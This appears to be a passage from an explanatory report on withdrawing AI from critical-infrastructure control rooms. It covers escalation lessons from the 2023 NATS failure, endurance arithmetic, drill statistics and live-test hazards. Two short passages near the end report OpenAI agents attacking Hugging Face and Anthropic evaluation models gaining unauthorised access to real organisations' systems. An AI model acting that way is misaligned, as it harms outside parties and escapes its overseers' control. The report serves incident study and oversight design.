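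| 10:58 | 2:26 | Managers discuss calling the design expert | They were concentrating on the repair, and no rule set a time limit |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives | Heavy traffic |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | Staff contact the design expert | Nobody had called while the specialist was travelling |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | The design expert calls the manufacturer | Full restarts failed until 12:28, and the fault message was unfamiliar |
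| 12:58 | 4:26 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the faulty plan | It first had to establish how the message queues were set up |
| 13:26 | 4:54 | Test flight plans go through | A database and login problem on one server |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes | Staff tested the repair before relying on it |

The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, found a remedy in 19 minutes, after everyone else had failed to find one for more than four hours. It told the panel that the engineers' earlier work had helped it to rule out several causes, so a call at 08:35 might not have produced an answer by 08:54. Even so, NATS concluded that an earlier call would most likely have led to a faster repair.

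The engineers had set the message switch, which passes flight plans to the processing system, to hold back new messages. They believed that nothing was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and searched for a more complicated fault. But the faulty plan was already in a different queue, which sent it again whenever the processing system reconnected, so each restart ended in another shutdown. Staff who restart an AI could make the same mistake if the input that caused its error is still waiting in a queue.

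NATS lists compliance with the escalation rules among the day's positive outcomes, and staff would have earned full marks in an exercise that scored them on following those rules. But the rules worked one level at a time and contained little about time limits. People on the incident calls suggested contacting the design expert or the manufacturer, but the team kept trying to solve the problem and contacted them later. Engineers also had no single document listing which suppliers offered support and how to reach them.

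NATS had no single person in charge of the whole incident. It used joint decision-making, with separate teams for the technical response, tactical decisions and company strategy. According to its investigation, a single person with an overall view might have escalated sooner, but one person can also lose track of a complex incident. For an AI fault, the shift leader could keep track of the time while someone else deals with the technical problem.

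According to the company's report, the manufacturer would have found the remedy at 11:23 if the specialist had not spent 95 minutes travelling and everything else had taken the same time. Automatic processing would then have resumed at about 12:52 instead of 14:27. NATS doubts that this would have changed its decision at 10:45 to restrict flights, because staff could type in only about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in busy periods. But the restrictions could presumably have ended sooner.

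Having a specialist on site at all times would have avoided the specialist's journey. NATS estimated that this would require 102 more engineers and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. To pay for itself, it would have to prevent a failure as costly as this one every four to nine years. The panel thought full cover might not be justified but saw a case for it in the busy summer months. Telephoning the design expert at 10:12, when the specialist set out, would have cost almost nothing.

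Calling the manufacturer early also has drawbacks. NATS warns that suppliers called about every fault may become slower to respond, that its own engineers would gain less experience, and that briefing an outsider can delay a simple repair. These are good reasons not to call within five minutes, but they do not justify waiting four hours, by which time the stored flight data had run out.

People also disagreed about how long they had. The air traffic system held four hours of flight data, and some staff assumed that restrictions would be needed only near the end of that period. Air traffic operations staff knew that the data would go out of date and planned to act sooner. Approvers who believe they have twice as long as they do will not hurry, so a request to withdraw an AI should include the deadline.

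In July 2024, NATS reported that the software's original 2018 version contained a check that would have set the faulty plan aside for manual handling and processed the rest. The manufacturer left this check out of its 2021 rewrite, and NATS had not known the check existed. An update to an AI could remove a safeguard in the same way. Companies should therefore retest automatic fallback after each update, including whether it can reject one bad input without shutting down the whole function.

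NATS has since revised its command structure for incidents. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) also records the first cross-industry exercise, in February 2025, with others planned every year. On 30 July 2025, another technical failure at NATS lasted 20 minutes and led to more than 150 cancellations, according to International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years*. The regulator credits the company's response with averting disruption on the scale of 2023. That may be right, but we cannot tell from the two incidents how much of the difference came from better escalation and how much from an easier fault. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026), all 34 of the panel's recommendations were complete or built into continuing work by June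 2026.

### Telling the people affected

Escalating a problem inside a company does not warn anyone outside it. NATS told Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, that it needed restrictions at 10:43, more than two hours after the failure. Virgin Atlantic noticed the problem two minutes later from delays to its departure slots, and one group of regional airports learned of it from BBC News. The grid company's neighbours would likewise have no warning if it withdrew its AI and the wind farms' output suddenly changed. The operator does not need their permission, but somebody else on the shift should ring them while she works.

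Sometimes an outside party notices an incident first, and it can then take days to trace it to the AI that caused it. This happened in July 2026, in a case outside control rooms. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No approval procedure could have helped before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. A control room can shorten this delay by giving its neighbours a phone number for the operator, who can check the AI's log during the call.

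### A limit on the wait

The grid company can combine the three arrangements. Software withdraws the AI for faults that are easy to define, such as an outdated reading. The operator may withdraw it for anything else, consulting the manager if time allows. Returning control to the AI is rarely urgent, so it always requires the manager's approval, with the supplier's advice. The same division would suit isolation, where the company has already named who can approve each stage.

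"If time allows" should be replaced with a specific time limit. The stages of the company's recovery other than approval took 20 minutes, which leaves five of the 25 minutes for asking permission. But the operator cannot count from the start of the fault, because she does not know when it began. If she had taken ten minutes to notice this fault instead of six, only one minute would have been left. The company could therefore allow two minutes from the operator's first call, accept that this will sometimes be too long, and let her act at once if the flow is already near its limit. If the manager does not answer within two minutes, the operator withdraws the AI.

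An exercise can test this rule by making the manager hard to reach in some runs, perhaps because he is in a lift, and wrong in others. For example, he might answer promptly but insist that the AI is fine because his own screen shows the same frozen reading. The evaluator records whether the operator acts at two minutes or keeps calling him. In other runs, the AI should be working properly and the manager should have information the operator lacks, to test whether his advice stops her from switching the AI off unnecessarily.

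To compare the arrangements fairly, the company should run the same mixture of healthy and faulty cases with two groups of crews, one that needs the manager's approval before withdrawing the AI and one that can act alone. The results would show how many mistaken withdrawals the manager prevented, how many correct ones he blocked and how many minutes he added. The £150,000 comparison had to rely on assumed values for all three.

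## How long operation can continue in degraded mode

After the grid company's operators switch off the AI, they have to do its work until somebody repairs it. The repair might take an hour, or several weeks if the supplier's engineers cannot reach the site. Endurance is how long the company can maintain its minimum service level without the AI.

Companies can use simple arithmetic to estimate how long they could operate in degraded mode, and agencies in Australia and the United States have set targets for this. The best-documented cases are two cyberattacks, on Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, after which staff did part of their work by hand for weeks. Both attacks disrupted the staff's usual computers, not an AI. Losing an AI that had been making their decisions may be harder to cope with.

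### The shortest of five limits

A control room's endurance in degraded mode is the time until it falls too far behind with its work or runs out of qualified people, supplies, sound equipment or reliable data, whichever happens first.

endurance = the shortest of the backlog, staff, data, supply and equipment limits

| Limit | Calculation | The grid company without its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work backlog | Longest acceptable queue ÷ growth per hour | 90 tasks ÷ 15 an hour = 6 hours |
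| Qualified staff | Hours of work available ÷ people needed at once | 108 ÷ 3 = 36 hours |
| Age of the last trusted data | Largest tolerable error ÷ growth of the error | 48 MW ÷ 1 MW an hour = 48 hours |
| Fuel and supplies | Usable stock ÷ consumption | 3,600 litres ÷ 50 litres an hour = 72 hours |
| Equipment condition | Time until wear or a missed inspection puts something vital out of service | 240 hours |

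In this example, the data are the last wind forecast, and the fuel is for the control room's backup generator. The 108 hours are what the company's qualified operators can work between them before too many need a long rest.

The control room receives 60 tasks an hour, such as an alarm to check, a wind farm to adjust or a maintenance request to answer. Three operators who spend four minutes on each task clear 45 an hour, so the backlog grows by 15 an hour. The company has decided that no task should wait more than two hours. The operators can clear 90 tasks in that time, and the backlog reaches 90 after six hours.

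The company can therefore operate in degraded mode for six hours, although it has enough staff for 36 hours and enough fuel for 72. More diesel would not extend that time. The problem is easy to miss early on, because after two hours only 30 tasks are waiting and the operators are still fresh.

The backlog limit depends on the small difference between the rate at which tasks arrive and the rate at which operators clear them, so a modest error in either rate changes it a lot. The queue would reach 90 in 4.6 hours if operators cleared 10 per cent fewer tasks than expected, and in 8.6 hours if they cleared 10 per cent more. A company needs to measure how fast its staff work by hand before it can trust the limit.

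Consumption can also change when people take over. Suppose a water works has enough coagulant for 30 days at the doses its AI sets. If operators add a fifth more to be safe, it lasts 25 days. Equipment may wear faster too, for example if operators run one pump day and night when the AI had been sharing the load among several.

### Shedding low-priority work

Operators can postpone tasks that do not affect the minimum service level, such as reviewing requests for maintenance next month. The company could also put a fourth operator at the desks, but it would then run out of rested operators sooner.

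| Response | Tasks arriving per hour | Tasks cleared per hour | Backlog limit | Staff limit | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 | 6 hours | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Postpone 10 tasks an hour | 50 | 45 | 18 hours | 36 hours | 18 hours |
| Postpone 20 tasks an hour | 40 | 45 | None | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Add a fourth operator | 60 | 60 | None, on average | 27 hours | 27 hours |

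Postponing 20 tasks an hour gives the best result, and staffing then becomes the first limit reached. The table overstates the benefit of a fourth operator, because a crew that can only just keep up will fall behind whenever several tasks arrive together.

Operators should start postponing work early. If they wait five hours, the queue will hold 75 tasks, and 15 more arriving at once would bring it to the limit. With 40 tasks arriving and 45 cleared each hour, they would then need 15 hours to clear the backlog of 75. A list of tasks that can wait, agreed in advance, would save them from sorting the queue while it grows.

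The postponed work still has to be done. After 36 hours, 720 tasks are waiting. If the AI and the staff together can clear 80 tasks an hour once the AI is restored, and 60 new ones arrive each hour, they will need another 36 hours to catch up.

Some of the postponed tasks will also become urgent. Suppose half do so a day after being postponed. From the 24th hour, the crew has 50 urgent tasks an hour instead of 40, and the queue grows by five an hour until it reaches 90 at the 42nd hour. This makes no difference to a company whose staff can last only 36 hours, but a company that solved its staffing problem would still be unable to operate for three days.

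Some services can serve fewer customers as well as drop tasks. NATS did this in 2023, when it restricted flights because staff could enter so few flight plans by hand. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that energy and transport companies can prioritize some customers over others when capacity is short, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way. A water works would have to rely more on postponing its own maintenance and paperwork.

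### What the targets cover

The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA's target, from May 2026, is safe isolated operation "for weeks to months". The essay on petrochemical plants proposes that an institution be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008-2) contains two durations that planners could easily mistake for endurance targets.

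| Target | Duration | What staff have to do without | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3 months | The internet and all networks and systems outside the vital ones | Critical services |
| CISA | Weeks to months | Outside networks, and possibly vendors and cloud-hosted tools | An agreed service to critical customers |
| The essay | 72 hours | AI only | Core operations within agreed limits |
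| EOP-008-2 | At most 2 hours to switch to the backup; at least 2 continuous hours of running on it in an annual test | The main control centre | The control centre's functions |

Australia's three-month target is meant to make companies plan properly, Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate told iTnews in *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. A company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, she said, but not for three months without some effect on the business. The target is not an engineering estimate of how long a crisis would last, and the agency cannot enforce it because it isn't a regulator.

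CISA's range is harder to test against, since three weeks and six months both fit it. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says operators should plan to lose remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools, in addition to facing the unreliable networks and vendors that CISA expects in a conflict. CISA has begun pilot assessments of operators' ability to work in isolation, which could eventually provide better evidence than any target.

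Under both targets, a company that relies on a cloud-hosted AI loses it for the whole period of isolation, though neither agency says so. A three-month target for isolation is therefore also a three-month target for working without that AI, which is 30 times as long as the essay's 72 hours.

Of these sources, only the essay has a target specifically for AI, but it doesn't explain why the target is 72 hours rather than 24 or 200. It also assumes that the plant's ordinary controls, alarms and safety systems still work. A plant could meet this target and still fail on the first day of isolation if its ordinary controls needed a login server in the office.

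EOP-008-2 does not specify how long a grid operator must be able to run from its backup centre. If the main centre fails unexpectedly, the operator does not need a third site to back up the backup. If it expects the loss to last more than six months, it has six months to submit a plan for restoring what it has lost. It could therefore depend for half a year on a centre that it had tested for two hours at a time. An older version was slightly stricter on paper. NERC's *Review of EOP-008-1* quotes a requirement that plans cover backup "for the time it takes to restore" the main centre, and the current version leaves out those words. FERC, the US energy regulator, still listed the current version among its approved standards in 2025.

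A backup centre may run the same AI as the main one. In that case, the annual test would provide no evidence about working without the AI.

After shedding low-priority work, the grid company can operate in degraded mode for 36 hours, half the 72 the essay proposes. To reach 72, it would need twice as many hours of qualified work, a forecast that stays usable for an extra day, and a way to handle postponed tasks that become urgent. It has exactly enough fuel for 72 hours.

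Operating in degraded mode for three months would require a permanent rota, so the staffing limit would no longer depend on how long one group of people can keep going. Staffing three desks day and night takes 504 hours of work a week, or 13 people at 40 hours each, with no allowance for illness or leave. Postponing 20 tasks an hour would leave about 43,000 undone after three months. Many would be maintenance tasks, and postponing them would eventually shorten the life of the equipment.

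### Ukraine after December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers used legitimate logins to open circuit breakers at several Ukrainian power companies. More than 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT (2016), the US government's team for cyberattacks on industrial control systems. Field staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours.

Normal control took far longer to return. The companies were still working in a constrained mode about nine weeks after the attack, according to a US government report of 25 February 2016 cited in E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers had also corrupted the built-in software of communication devices at substations, which helps explain why repairing the control centres was not enough.

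Customers got their service back the same day, and the companies kept it going for at least nine weeks without their full control systems. This is encouraging for grid companies that wonder whether manual switching can last longer than a weekend. But "constrained" does not measure output or the number of extra people the companies needed. Staffing was probably the tightest limit, since somebody has to travel to a substation to operate it by hand. Even so, a grid company could not work out a rota from this case.

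CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* says that the US account relies on interviews with company personnel. The companies improvised much of their response. iTnews contrasts the way their engineers isolated substations by hand during the attack with the tested plans that Australia wants. Improvisation worked for people who could still operate the equipment on site, but it might work less well for operators who had only supervised an AI.

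### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Much better output figures are available for the Norsk Hydro attack. Late on 18 March 2019, an employee noticed a ransom note on a computer screen. About four hours later, the company decided to shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). In its first status report, Hydro said it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual procedures as far as possible.

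The company's energy and alumina production ran as normal, and its aluminium smelters kept up normal output with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into components for carmakers, builders and others, was the worst-hit business. The company's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019), *Update on cyber attack April 5* and *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019) describe its recovery. Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) covers the first days, and Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) gives a later figure.

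| Date | Days after 19 March | Extruded Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 2 | 50% of capacity |
| 28 March | 9 | Three units at 80–85% of output; Building Systems at 40–50%, up from 20% the day before |
| 5 April | 17 | The same three units at around 90% |
| 12 April | 24 | Whole business at 85–90% of "value creation" |
| 23 April | 35 | Whole business at around 85% of normal output |

The apparent decline after 5 April may not be real, because the later figures include the slower Building Systems unit and one of them measures value instead of output. The figures show more clearly that the business regained most of its production within nine days and then stayed somewhat below normal for weeks. A company with a minimum service level of 80 per cent would have missed it at first and met it later, while one with a minimum of 95 per cent would have missed it throughout.

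Idaho National Laboratory describes all 35,000 employees as working manually for about three weeks in one passage and nearly a month in another, and dates the start of the recovery to about four weeks after the attack. Hydro's own updates, written closer to the events, do not support this. Some businesses ran normally from the start, production at Extruded Solutions was recovering within days, and two other businesses still relied on extra manual work on day 24. The laboratory's estimate that full recovery took more than a year fits the updates better, since Hydro warned in them that restoring the computers would take time.

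There is no good figure for how many extra staff Hydro used. Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* describes retired employees who knew the old paper system and volunteered to return, but does not give their number. Microsoft helped with the recovery and had a reason to present it well. Hydro's chief financial officer said on 12 April that near-normal production was taking "a lot of extra efforts" from its staff. The production figures therefore don't show how hard people were working or whether they could have continued for three months. A company that adopts AI today may have no volunteers who know the old way of working in 20 years, because its retired operators will have spent their careers supervising the AI.

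Hydro's experience also shows why the age of trusted data matters. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a sales manager in Belgium who had printed the plant's entire order book a few hours before anyone discovered the attack. Staff built a complete manual system from that printout. In Hamburg, staff relied on lists of 16,000 spare parts that they had printed months earlier for their emergency plan. An old parts list is still mostly correct, but an order book from months earlier would have been nearly useless, so the Belgian plant was lucky that its printout was recent.

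The company ran its payroll in Brazil by copying the previous month's payments and removing people who had left. Its chief information officer called the result "about 90% accurate", according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. An employer can correct a wrong payment the following month, but a grid operator could not so easily correct the consequences of working from a month-old list of open and closed breakers. Each kind of data needs its own expiry date, and a fresh copy printed or stored before that date.

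Hydro was also not isolated in the way the Australian target describes. Customers sent orders by WhatsApp and fax, and Microsoft sent its own specialists. IT staff in Denmark bought a server and 25 PCs, programmed a new shop-floor system and introduced it at four plants, so some of the later output came from rebuilding rather than manual work. The five weeks of figures fit the lower end of CISA's range, but they cannot show that a company could manage the same period without outside help, let alone three months.

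### From a short drill to a longer claim

A grid company can test some of the limits on degraded operation in a few hours. It can calculate others, as long as each calculation begins with a measurement taken in degraded mode. It needs these methods because no company will switch off its AI for three months to find out whether it can operate without AI for that long.

Fuel is the easiest limit to calculate. If the backup generator burns 400 litres in eight hours at its normal load, it uses 50 litres an hour, and a tank with 3,600 usable litres will last 72 hours. The company should not add expected deliveries to this figure, because the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partner agencies expect operators to compete for fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

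To test how a crew handles a backlog, exercise staff can start a simulator run with 75 tasks already waiting, as there would be after five hours, and provide a two-day-old wind forecast. Evaluators then check whether the crew still clears 45 tasks an hour while searching a long list, and whether anyone notices an urgent task near the bottom. A two-hour run shows how people handle the conditions of a later stage, but they will be less tired than a real crew, so some runs should be held at the end of a normal shift.

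Handovers need their own test because a two-hour drill usually ends before the shift changes. The company could run three crews in turn for 40 minutes each. The first crew learns that a damaged cable limits one wind farm to below half its output, and evaluators check whether the third crew still knows.

Suppose crews in such drills lose 5 per cent of open items at each handover. Seventy-two hours of 12-hour shifts include five handovers, after which 77 per cent of the original items would remain. That estimate is a useful warning. The same calculation is meaningless over three months, because it leaves almost no items after 179 handovers, whereas crews would rediscover many lost items by checking the equipment.

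The effects of tiredness are harder to extrapolate. After shedding low-priority work, the grid company receives 40 tasks an hour and can clear 45. If its operators slow down by more than 11 per cent, the backlog starts to grow again. A slowdown of that size seems possible after several nights of manual work, but the fatigue experiments on students lasted only a few hours, so their results cannot be used to predict it.

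A short drill will also miss most rare events. If a severe storm hits the region once every two months on average, and storms arrive at random, the chance of at least one is about 78 per cent over three months but roughly 1 in 700 during a two-hour drill. A claim that operation can continue for three months has to account for a storm, so planners should add one to a simulator run.

Extrapolation can be too pessimistic as well. Extruded Solutions' output was at 50 per cent on the second day, but three of its units reached 80 to 85 per cent a week later. People find workarounds and get faster at tasks they repeat.

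The grid company controls the grid manually for one hour each month. Once it has enough qualified staff, it could extend one of these sessions each year to a full weekend, from Friday evening to Monday morning. The weekend would be quieter than weekdays, but 60 hours is long enough for a crew to return for a second shift and for some tasks postponed on Friday to become urgent.

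## What an exercise result can and cannot show

Suppose the grid company runs ten simulator exercises, and each time the shift brings the flow below the limit within 25 minutes. The company could still fail fairly often in real incidents. Ten runs are not many, the operators knew they were in an exercise, and the supplier may have updated the AI since.

The arithmetic for judging such a record applies to any kind of exercise, but none of the evidence on surprise or on the dangers of testing comes from an exercise that withdrew an AI from a control room. The evidence on surprise comes from simulator experiments with airline pilots, and the evidence on the dangers of testing from a nuclear reactor and an AI company's security tests.

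### Ten drills without a failure

If a company fails in a proportion p of all faults, its chance of passing n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills, all successful | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
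| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A company that fails in 26 per cent of faults would still pass ten drills in a row about one time in 20. A company that passes ten in a row may have a much lower failure rate, but ten drills are too few to show it. For more than about 30 drills, three divided by the number of drills is close to the failure rate at which a company would still pass them all one time in 20.

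If one drill ends in failure, the company needs 93 drills in total, instead of 59, to show that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Managers may be tempted to relabel the failed drill as a practice run, so they should decide beforehand which runs count.

The formula also assumes that the drills are independent, but repeated drills with one crew are not. Suppose one crew in five at a large company never thinks to check an independent meter and always fails, while the other crews always succeed, so the company's failure rate is 20 per cent. If the company drills one randomly chosen crew ten times, it has an 80 per cent chance of a perfect record. If it drills ten different crews once each, the chance is 11 per cent.

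Real crews differ less sharply, and statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent drills the results are worth:

equivalent independent drills = total drills ÷ (1 + (drills per crew − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between drills with the same crew is 0 if a crew's result in one drill doesn't help predict its result in the next, and 1 if every drill with that crew turns out the same. With six crews, ten drills each and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 drills provide about as much information as 11 drills, each with a different crew.

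Each drill is also practice for the next, so the company should report each crew's first encounter with a fault separately.

A company with six crews cannot test 59 independent ones. It can learn more from recovery times than from a count of passes, because a crew that recovers in 15 minutes is much further inside the 25-minute limit than one that takes 24. But estimating how often crews would exceed the limit requires an assumption about how the slowest times are distributed, and a few dozen runs are too few to check that assumption.

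### Runs that end before anyone withdraws the AI

Some runs end while the AI still has authority, so they have no withdrawal time. An ordinary average leaves these runs out, just as it leaves out the conflicts that students never resolved in the air traffic experiment. This makes the company look faster at withdrawing authority than it is.

Suppose the grid company runs the same fault with eight crews and stops each run after 25 minutes. Five crews withdraw the AI, after 7, 10, 13, 16 and 19 minutes. One run ends at 12 minutes because the simulator crashes. In the other two runs, the AI is still in control at 25 minutes.

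An analyst can keep all eight runs by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An unfinished run counts as in progress until it stops. To calculate the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the analyst multiplies, at each withdrawal, the share of runs in which the AI still has authority by the fraction of runs in progress that continue.

| Minute | Runs in progress | What happens | Estimated share with the AI still in control |
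|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | One withdrawal | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 10 | 7 | One withdrawal | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 12 | 6 | Simulator crashes | 75% |
| 13 | 5 | One withdrawal | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 16 | 4 | One withdrawal | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |
| 19 | 3 | One withdrawal | 45% × 2/3 = 30% |
| 25 | 2 | Exercise ends | 30% |

If the company drops the unfinished runs, its median withdrawal time is 13 minutes. With all eight runs, the median is 16 minutes, the earliest time by which the AI has been withdrawn in at least half of them. The choice matters more for estimating how often the company would miss its deadline. It has 25 minutes to recover and needs eight minutes to stabilise the flow, so it has to withdraw the AI within 17 minutes. One of the five completed runs (20 per cent) missed that deadline, but the estimate from all eight runs is 45 per cent. Both figures are rough because there were so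 few runs, and the lower one is also biased because it leaves out the unfinished runs.

The method assumes that a run ended for a reason unrelated to how the crew was doing. A simulator crash or a fixed finishing time meets this condition. If a controller stops a run because the crew is struggling, that run was more likely than the others to end badly had it continued, so the method would give too favourable a result. If the line disconnects before anyone withdraws the AI, the company should record a failure to withdraw it in time.

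The same method works for runs in which the exercise staff had to prompt the crew. In the frozen-reading exercise, a substation engineer telephones after 15 minutes if nobody has reacted. A run in which the engineer calls counts as unfinished at 15 minutes for unaided detection.

### Crews that know what is coming

In most exercises, the players know that something will go wrong and may have practised the same fault before. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how much this helps. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic simulator. The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure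 on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) near the ground.

All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, and some did not recognise what was happening. By the formula for clean records, 18 successes out of 18 would put the failure rate for only the familiar version below about 15 per cent.

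The experiment has some weaknesses. The pilot in the other seat worked for the researchers and helped only when asked, so the participants lacked the support of a normal colleague. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the researchers did not report checking whether the unfamiliar versions had surprised anyone.

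Landman and colleagues isolated surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Half flew the stall without a warning first. To keep that stall unexpected, the researchers told the pilots the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions, and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 without the warning and 1.4 with it.

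| | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Pilots who began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who switched off automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Pilots who used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All 20 pilots recovered safely in both versions, so an exercise that recorded only whether they recovered would not have shown the difference between the versions.

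Some of the extra two seconds probably came from looking away at the sickness scale. Control-room operators usually have minutes to respond, so surprise would not necessarily double their withdrawal time. The skipped steps are more worrying, because an operator who withdraws the AI but forgets to cancel its queued commands could cause trouble much later.

In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) distinguish surprise from startle, the body's reflex to a sudden, intense event. Subtle automation failures can surprise pilots without startling them. A search of a US database of aviation incidents found 4,361 reports that mentioned surprise and 583 that mentioned startle. Plausible but wrong advice from an AI, given without any alarm, is therefore a better exercise inject than a siren.

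It is hard to surprise people who know they are being tested. To allow for this, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used more scenarios designed to surprise than to startle. A control room can reduce the problem by announcing that an exercise will take place sometime in the next two months and getting staff to agree to take part, then adding the fault to a routine simulator session without telling them the day in advance.

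Planners should vary the fault too. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that modern aircraft can be in too many states for checklists to cover, so pilots also need to solve unfamiliar problems. Control room crews need the same skill when their AI can fail in ways its supplier has not listed. A crew that passes ten familiar faults may have learned only those ten, so the company should keep a few faults out of practice sessions and report the results on them separately. Variety also seems to be good training, since pilots who have practised on unpredictable scenarios cope better with new surprises.

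Managers can bias an exercise's result by choosing which crews take part. Suppose a company has ten crews, two of which would miss the time limit. A manager who picks the five crews he trusts most may well leave out both slow ones. Five crews drawn at random would include at least one slow crew 78 per cent of the time.

### What talk can settle

A tabletop discussion is a good way to find out who believes they have authority over the AI. Before it starts, each participant can write down who may switch the AI off at three in the morning. If the operator names the manager and the manager names the operator, they have quickly found a serious problem. If they talk first, junior participants may agree with the most senior person in the room.

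Finding out whether the operator would act in time takes a simulator, and some other questions need the real equipment.

| Question | Test that can answer it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who believes they may switch the AI off? | Discussion, with written answers first | Whether they would do it under pressure |
| Does the crew withdraw the AI in time? | Simulator exercise without warning | Whether the real AI and displays behave like the simulated ones |
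| Does the manager answer at night? | Unannounced telephone calls | Whether he makes a good decision |
| Do the wind farms stop following the AI? | Live test on one wind farm | Whether the switch works when the network is failing |
| Do customers stay connected without the AI? | Live disconnection | Whether they would on a busy day or with false readings |

A bad result in a discussion is much stronger evidence than a good one. If nobody at the table knows where the off switch is, the discussion alone shows that the company is not ready. But it can't show whether people who do know would use the switch quickly enough.

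### When a live test causes the accident

A live test can harm the service it is meant to protect. The worst example is the April 1986 test at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. To make the plant safer during a power cut, engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators took over.

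The test plan required a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts of heat. The regional grid controller needed the plant's electricity, so the test was delayed by about nine hours and left to a night shift that had not prepared for it. Early on 26 April, the power dropped to about 30 megawatts. The operators pulled out more control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, but raised the power to only about 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test even though the power was below the planned minimum.

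The reactor was unstable at such low power. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods entered the core and, because of their design, briefly increased the power. The reactor exploded, and about 30 people died within months. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the design more than they had at first. They also criticised the planners for treating the test as mainly electrical and giving too little attention to the reactor.

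Most control rooms could never cause an accident on that scale, and a safer reactor might have survived the same mistakes. But the planning errors could happen anywhere. For example, a company might treat an AI disconnection as an IT job and not ask the grid engineers how it would affect the power line.

AI companies have had accidents with live tests too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its AI models had to break into practice computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment, the models could reach the internet. They gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

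The earliest of the three incidents was in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a check of a few dozen runs would almost certainly have missed them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That may be right, but the company has a stake in this explanation, and it published its post before any independent review. Fortune (2026) based its report on the same post, so that report is not separate confirmation.

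Anthropic had removed some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do without them. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The grid company faces a similar choice. Turning off other alarms during a live disconnection would make the exercise more realistic, but staff should leave every alarm and automatic protection on and use a simulator to test what happens when these fail.

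| Hazard | Earlier case | Safeguard for a live AI disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions move outside the plan | Chernobyl ran at 200 megawatts instead of at least 700 | Set numerical limits for starting, and postpone the test if they are not met |
| The test slips to an unprepared shift | The delay at Chernobyl | Cancel if the briefed crew has to go home |
| The test can reach systems outside it | The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests | Check every connection just before the start, and confirm the limits with suppliers |
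| Nobody notices outside harm | Anthropic's models had reached real systems up to three months before it found out | Monitor the effects on neighbouring grids live, and read the logs the same day |
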